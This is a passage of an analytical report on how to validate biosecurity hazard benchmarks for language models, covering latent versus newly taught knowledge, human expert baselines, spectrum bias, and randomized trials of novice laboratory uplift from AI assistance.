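No single control is enough, but they work well in combination. The clearest evidence of new knowledge would come from a filtered, helpful-only model that improved on written-answer questions about facts in the papers but not on those about other facts. Fewer refusals, a multiple-choice format and latent knowledge could not readily explain that pattern.

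The same model would then be a good known-high group for testing the benchmark. If its score rose mainly on questions about the facts it had learned, the developer could conclude that the benchmark detects new knowledge of the kind in the papers. This result alone would not show that the benchmark detects knowledge of other subjects or knowledge that models acquire in pretraining.

### Does it matter for risk whether knowledge is old or new?

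Someone who wants to misuse a model may care only about what it can do in the end, not whether it gained that ability in pretraining or fine-tuning. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss followed this reasoning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that the tools and software around a model can make the system more capable than the model alone. On this view, evaluators should test the strongest system an attacker could plausibly build, regardless of where its abilities came from.

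Donoway and colleagues think the distinction matters for safety because it affects who can obtain a capability and how easily. People with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing power. Teaching a new one requires more information, so the barrier is higher and more predictable. For example, a program of a few thousand bits brought out much of a model's ability in school maths, while teaching a model the contents of 265 texts took hundreds of millions of tokens.

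However, teaching a model new knowledge doesn't always take much compute, as the retraining of the filtered protein models showed. Those researchers already had the right sequences, whereas an attacker may struggle to find the right data. Someone who has the relevant papers may not need to train a model, since they can put the papers in a capable general model's prompt.

Which side is right depends on the decision. An evaluator judging a finished system mainly needs to know what it can do. A company deciding whether to release a model's parameters also needs to know what other people could turn the model into, and how hard that would be. If the model has latent hazardous knowledge, the company should treat that knowledge as almost available. If outsiders would have to teach the model that knowledge, the company can ask who has the necessary texts and whether the model makes those texts more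 useful.

### Human experts as a comparison group

Using human experts as the group known to have high hazard knowledge avoids the question of whether a fine-tuning run worked. But only 32.4% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review included a human baseline.

Experts' scores can still be hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions. Three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%. Novices helped by language models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

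There are reasons to doubt that a novice with a chatbot is a better virologist than the experts, which is what these scores would mean if taken literally. A question can have several right options, and under strict marking someone who knows the subject well can miss one of them and get no credit. Models may also be better than people at this kind of written test.

Results from people are hard to apply to models for a more basic reason. Virologists who can answer troubleshooting questions have usually worked in a laboratory, so their scores may also reflect practical skill. A language model can acquire the written knowledge without that experience.

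Comparing experts with complete novices also makes a benchmark look better than it is. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test may easily separate very sick patients from very healthy people but do badly with patients doctors find hard to diagnose. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies, which found that designs that recruited patients and healthy controls separately tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* describes the same problem in cancer screening, where tests developed on advanced cases must later find early ones.

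Developers face a similar task when they compare a new model with a slightly older one. To check whether a benchmark can detect such small differences, its makers could include groups between the extremes, such as biology undergraduates and researchers from neighbouring fields. They could also test copies of a model that have learned 10%, 20% or 40% of a set of facts. The scores should rise with the amount learned.

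### Why a clean gap doesn't show that a test predicts harm

Even if new knowledge is the only possible cause of a score gap, the gap shows only that the benchmark detects that knowledge, not that the knowledge would help anyone cause harm. An attacker would still have to ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers, obtain materials and carry out the work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes their scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". The test questions stand in for a danger, and the score stands in for the model's answers.

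Safety engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Yu and colleagues use a worked example about copyright to show how many steps it takes to get from a benchmark score to an estimate of risk. They multiply a model's failure rate of 0.6% by estimates of how often users make relevant requests, how many requests the service receives, how often infringement leads to a legal claim and how much such a claim costs. The result is an expected cost of about $10,000 a year, but only the failure rate comes from the benchmark. For biological weapons, nobody has reliable figures for most of the other steps, so we can't assume that doubling a hazard score doubles the risk.

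The best public evidence on this problem comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, which they chose for their performance on relevant biology benchmarks. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core of that process.

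Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. The estimate from all the tasks combined is that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

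Results on written and computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose by a somewhat smaller factor. The benefit did not extend to long-form virology questions, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which the study treats as similar.

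Wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of manual skill, could explain the weaker laboratory result. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. So besides leaving out manual skill, the benchmarks may have overestimated how much useful knowledge the models would provide in a real conversation.

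The trial may understate how much models can help other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions an analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the barrier posed by skills learned only through practice. It also suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous biology experience changed the models' effect on growing cells, but nearly everyone in the trial was a novice. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones score much higher on some troubleshooting tests.

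Other trials with human participants don't settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies from 2023 onward. Most found no significant benefit, but the two earlier laboratory trials on the list had only 8 and 10 participants. One study reported improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, but it gave no statistical test, so the difference between the models is only suggestive.

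None of these results directly tests whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues compared people who had strong models with people who had none, but did not compare high-scoring models with low-scoring ones. Their trial shows that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee a large benefit for novices, but a model with a weak score might have helped even less.

Researchers in other fields can make that comparison. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, compared models' scores with their results on three tests of real-world forecasting. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, although each comparison included only four to six models. A hazard benchmark can't be checked this way because the real-world outcome would be an attack.

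The nearest safe substitute would be a trial in which separate groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks, each group using a model with a different benchmark score. If the completion rate were 5% with one model and 10% with another, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people if they measured progress through the stages of each task, as Hong and colleagues did.

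The trial would also need to include scores from general tests. More capable models may help more in a laboratory whatever the subject, so a hazard benchmark could predict novices' progress just because it tracks general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, calls the additional information a test provides its "incremental validity". WMDP-Bio would have incremental validity only if adding its scores to those from a general test, such as MMLU, improved predictions of novices' progress.
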